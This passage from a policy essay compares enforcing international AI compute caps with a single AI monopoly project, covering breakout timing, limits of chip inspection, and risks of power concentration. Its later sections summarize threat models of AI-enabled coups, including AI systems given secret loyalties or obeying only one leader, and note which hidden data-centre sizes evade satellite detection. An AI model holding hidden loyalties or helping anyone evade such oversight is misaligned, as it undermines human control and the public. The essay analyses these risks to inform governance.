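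Faster breakouts require faster inspections, which cost more. In the main example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also prove that they are doing equal amounts of safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, an American and Chinese pause would need to last from 2035 to 2040.

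Two countries at the same level are a harder case, because a country that cheats is ahead from the first day it does so. The result then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. In the model, no agreement is worthwhile if six months is enough, and an agreement lasts about a year if it takes 12 months.

The model probably overstates the danger of breakouts in one respect, because it counts being overtaken as a defeat. In its own simulation, the weaker country overtakes the leader but then loses. The leader waits out a three-year pause, restarts, and is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, at about month 40. A brief lead matters only if a government can use it to do something irreversible, such as disabling its rival's data centres.

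A single project far ahead of everyone else has less to fear from outsiders, because an outsider would have to build the chips and do several generations of research before it could threaten the project. The outsider's w is therefore low, whereas under a shared cap any member that cheats first has a w close to one. This is the best argument for a monopoly as a way of enforcing limits, and it applies even to people who dislike monopolies for other reasons.

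The same lead makes insiders more dangerous. A host government that took over the project's site would already have the best model, the chips to improve it and the staff who could do it, so its breakout time would be close to zero. For this reason, Forethought's international design puts half the data centres outside the United States and gives the other founders switches. An outsider that stole the model's weights would also skip most of the delay.

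### What inspectors can find today

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of detecting breaches into three jobs: watching the chips that governments know about, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could do the first two with known methods, because governments could cut the electricity to any suspicious site and, if necessary, halt chip production.

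Finding hidden chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. More work could identify many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay unaccounted for.

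Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs a row of cooling towers that would look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is a single study with public images, so intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide those data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

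How much this matters depends on the limit. The proposals they reviewed ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the MIRI draft, to 10²⁷ FLOP, in a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to pass each limit if every H100 ran at half its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Limit | 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
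|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 23 days | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 months | 23 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 63 years | 6 years | 8 months |

Present methods could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁷ fairly well, because only a very large hidden site could exceed it soon enough to matter. They could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ without informants and a lot of luck. But governments would have to keep lowering the higher limit as training methods improved, which would bring them steadily closer to the situation in the first row.

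Inspectors also need to know what a registered chip is doing. In principle, a company could attach a mathematical proof to each calculation and reveal nothing else about its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates that this takes 500,000 times as much compute as the calculation itself. It cites an example in which proving one answer from a modest language model took 803 seconds. For now, inspectors will have to depend on cruder methods like those in the MIRI draft.

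Some people think that cruder methods are enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work beside a laboratory's staff, question them, and use AI agents to search the company's files. It compares an unapproved training run to an aeroplane trying to take off without the control tower noticing. Such inspections could plausibly work at an American company with thousands of employees, any of whom might talk. They would reveal little about a site that governments do not suspect exists, or about a state that controls what its scientists may say. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments may spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors.

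NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, considers the whole approach mistaken. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories and talent. It also thinks a slowdown would suit China, which could hurry while others waited. The first objection is weaker than it looks, since the chip proposals count and cap those inputs, except for talent, which nobody has found a good way to count. The second objection is fair if China can hide its progress.

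The larger gap is in the penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss what happens after detection, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doesn't cover enforcement. Researchers know much more about raising the chance of detection, p, than about raising the penalty, F, although the game depends equally on both. Governments have done little on either. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity for them.

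### The power to forbid and the power to build

Enforcing a cap gives officials the power to refuse training runs, search laboratories, switch off chips and punish people who do banned research. They can abuse this power by approving their friends' projects and delaying their critics', or by passing on the secrets they see. But the officials have no better AI than the people they inspect. If governments stopped supporting the officials, the inspected companies would still have their chips and most of their engineers, and could resume their work.

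A monopoly gives its operators the power to build and use AI that nobody else has. They could use it to design weapons, break into computers, plan campaigns or make money, and each use might add to their lead. Outsiders could not easily take this power back, because they would have weaker tools. A monopoly also needs the power to forbid rival projects, and the same government might hold both powers.

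Shared limits can also concentrate power if officials apply them selectively. If every AI chip needed a new licence each day, an authority could gain a monopoly within a day by renewing only its own licences, without training any models. Officials who see every laboratory's methods would also have a head start if their government decided to break the limits. Both dangers are greater when one country controls the inspections.

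*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is useful for comparing the two kinds of power. It starts from the fact that someone who wants to seize a country has always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and sometimes they refuse. Capable AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
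- The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

A compute cap is most effective against exclusive access to a far better system, because nobody may build one. It would also give researchers time to learn how to detect secret loyalties before models became good at hiding them. It does much less about obedient AI, because a president could still use existing models in the army and the civil service, and a cap would not reduce whatever ability they already have to replace people. Other laws would have to require military AI to refuse illegal orders.

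A monopoly makes all three routes easier, because its purpose is exclusive access and a plotter would have to win over only one organisation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model cannot control them all. A government with a single project cannot do this, but it could still follow their other recommendations, including auditing for secret loyalties, enforcing rules against misuse, and sharing the strongest systems with several groups, such as courts and legislatures.

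### Whether one project with checks could be safer than a few firms

Supporters of a single project reply that a handful of unelected executives already hold most of the power over AI. Forethought's note on a single Western project leaves open how much power would be concentrated anyway with several projects, and how well one project could use checks and balances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a partnership of American allies and private companies that might eventually do most of the largest training runs. It acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and says this drawback should be weighed against gains in safety, security and legitimacy.

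One project also means fewer people in a position to try a coup. If each of four companies has a 3% chance that its leaders attempt to seize power, and rivals, courts or the government stop two out of three attempts, the chance that one of the four succeeds is about 4%. A single project would be a greater temptation, so the chance of an attempt there might be 10%. Its checks would then have to stop 60% of attempts to do as well as the four companies. If they stopped 80%, the risk would be half as large. These figures are guesses, but they show that the comparison depends mainly on how good the checks would be, and not just on the number of projects.

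A coalition would probably have better checks on its power than one government. Forethought expects countries that join a shared project to demand such checks, because none wants to be at the mercy of the others. A national project would depend on one country's legislature and courts to check it, and that country's government would also be its main customer. Design matters a great deal in either case. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which studies an American government project, warns that a careless or insecure version could damage national security more than leaving development to companies would.

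The 60% figure also assumes that the checks keep working as the project's AI improves, and Hadshar and Davidson found no convincing way to guarantee that. Forethought notes that in a very rapid takeoff, the first project could choose whether to hand power back to others. Competing firms would pose a similar problem if one pulled far enough ahead, though its rivals and its government would at least start with their own chips, engineers and models. A single project's members would need to hold the switches, the keys and their own copies of strong models before its first large training run, because afterwards they could only ask for them.
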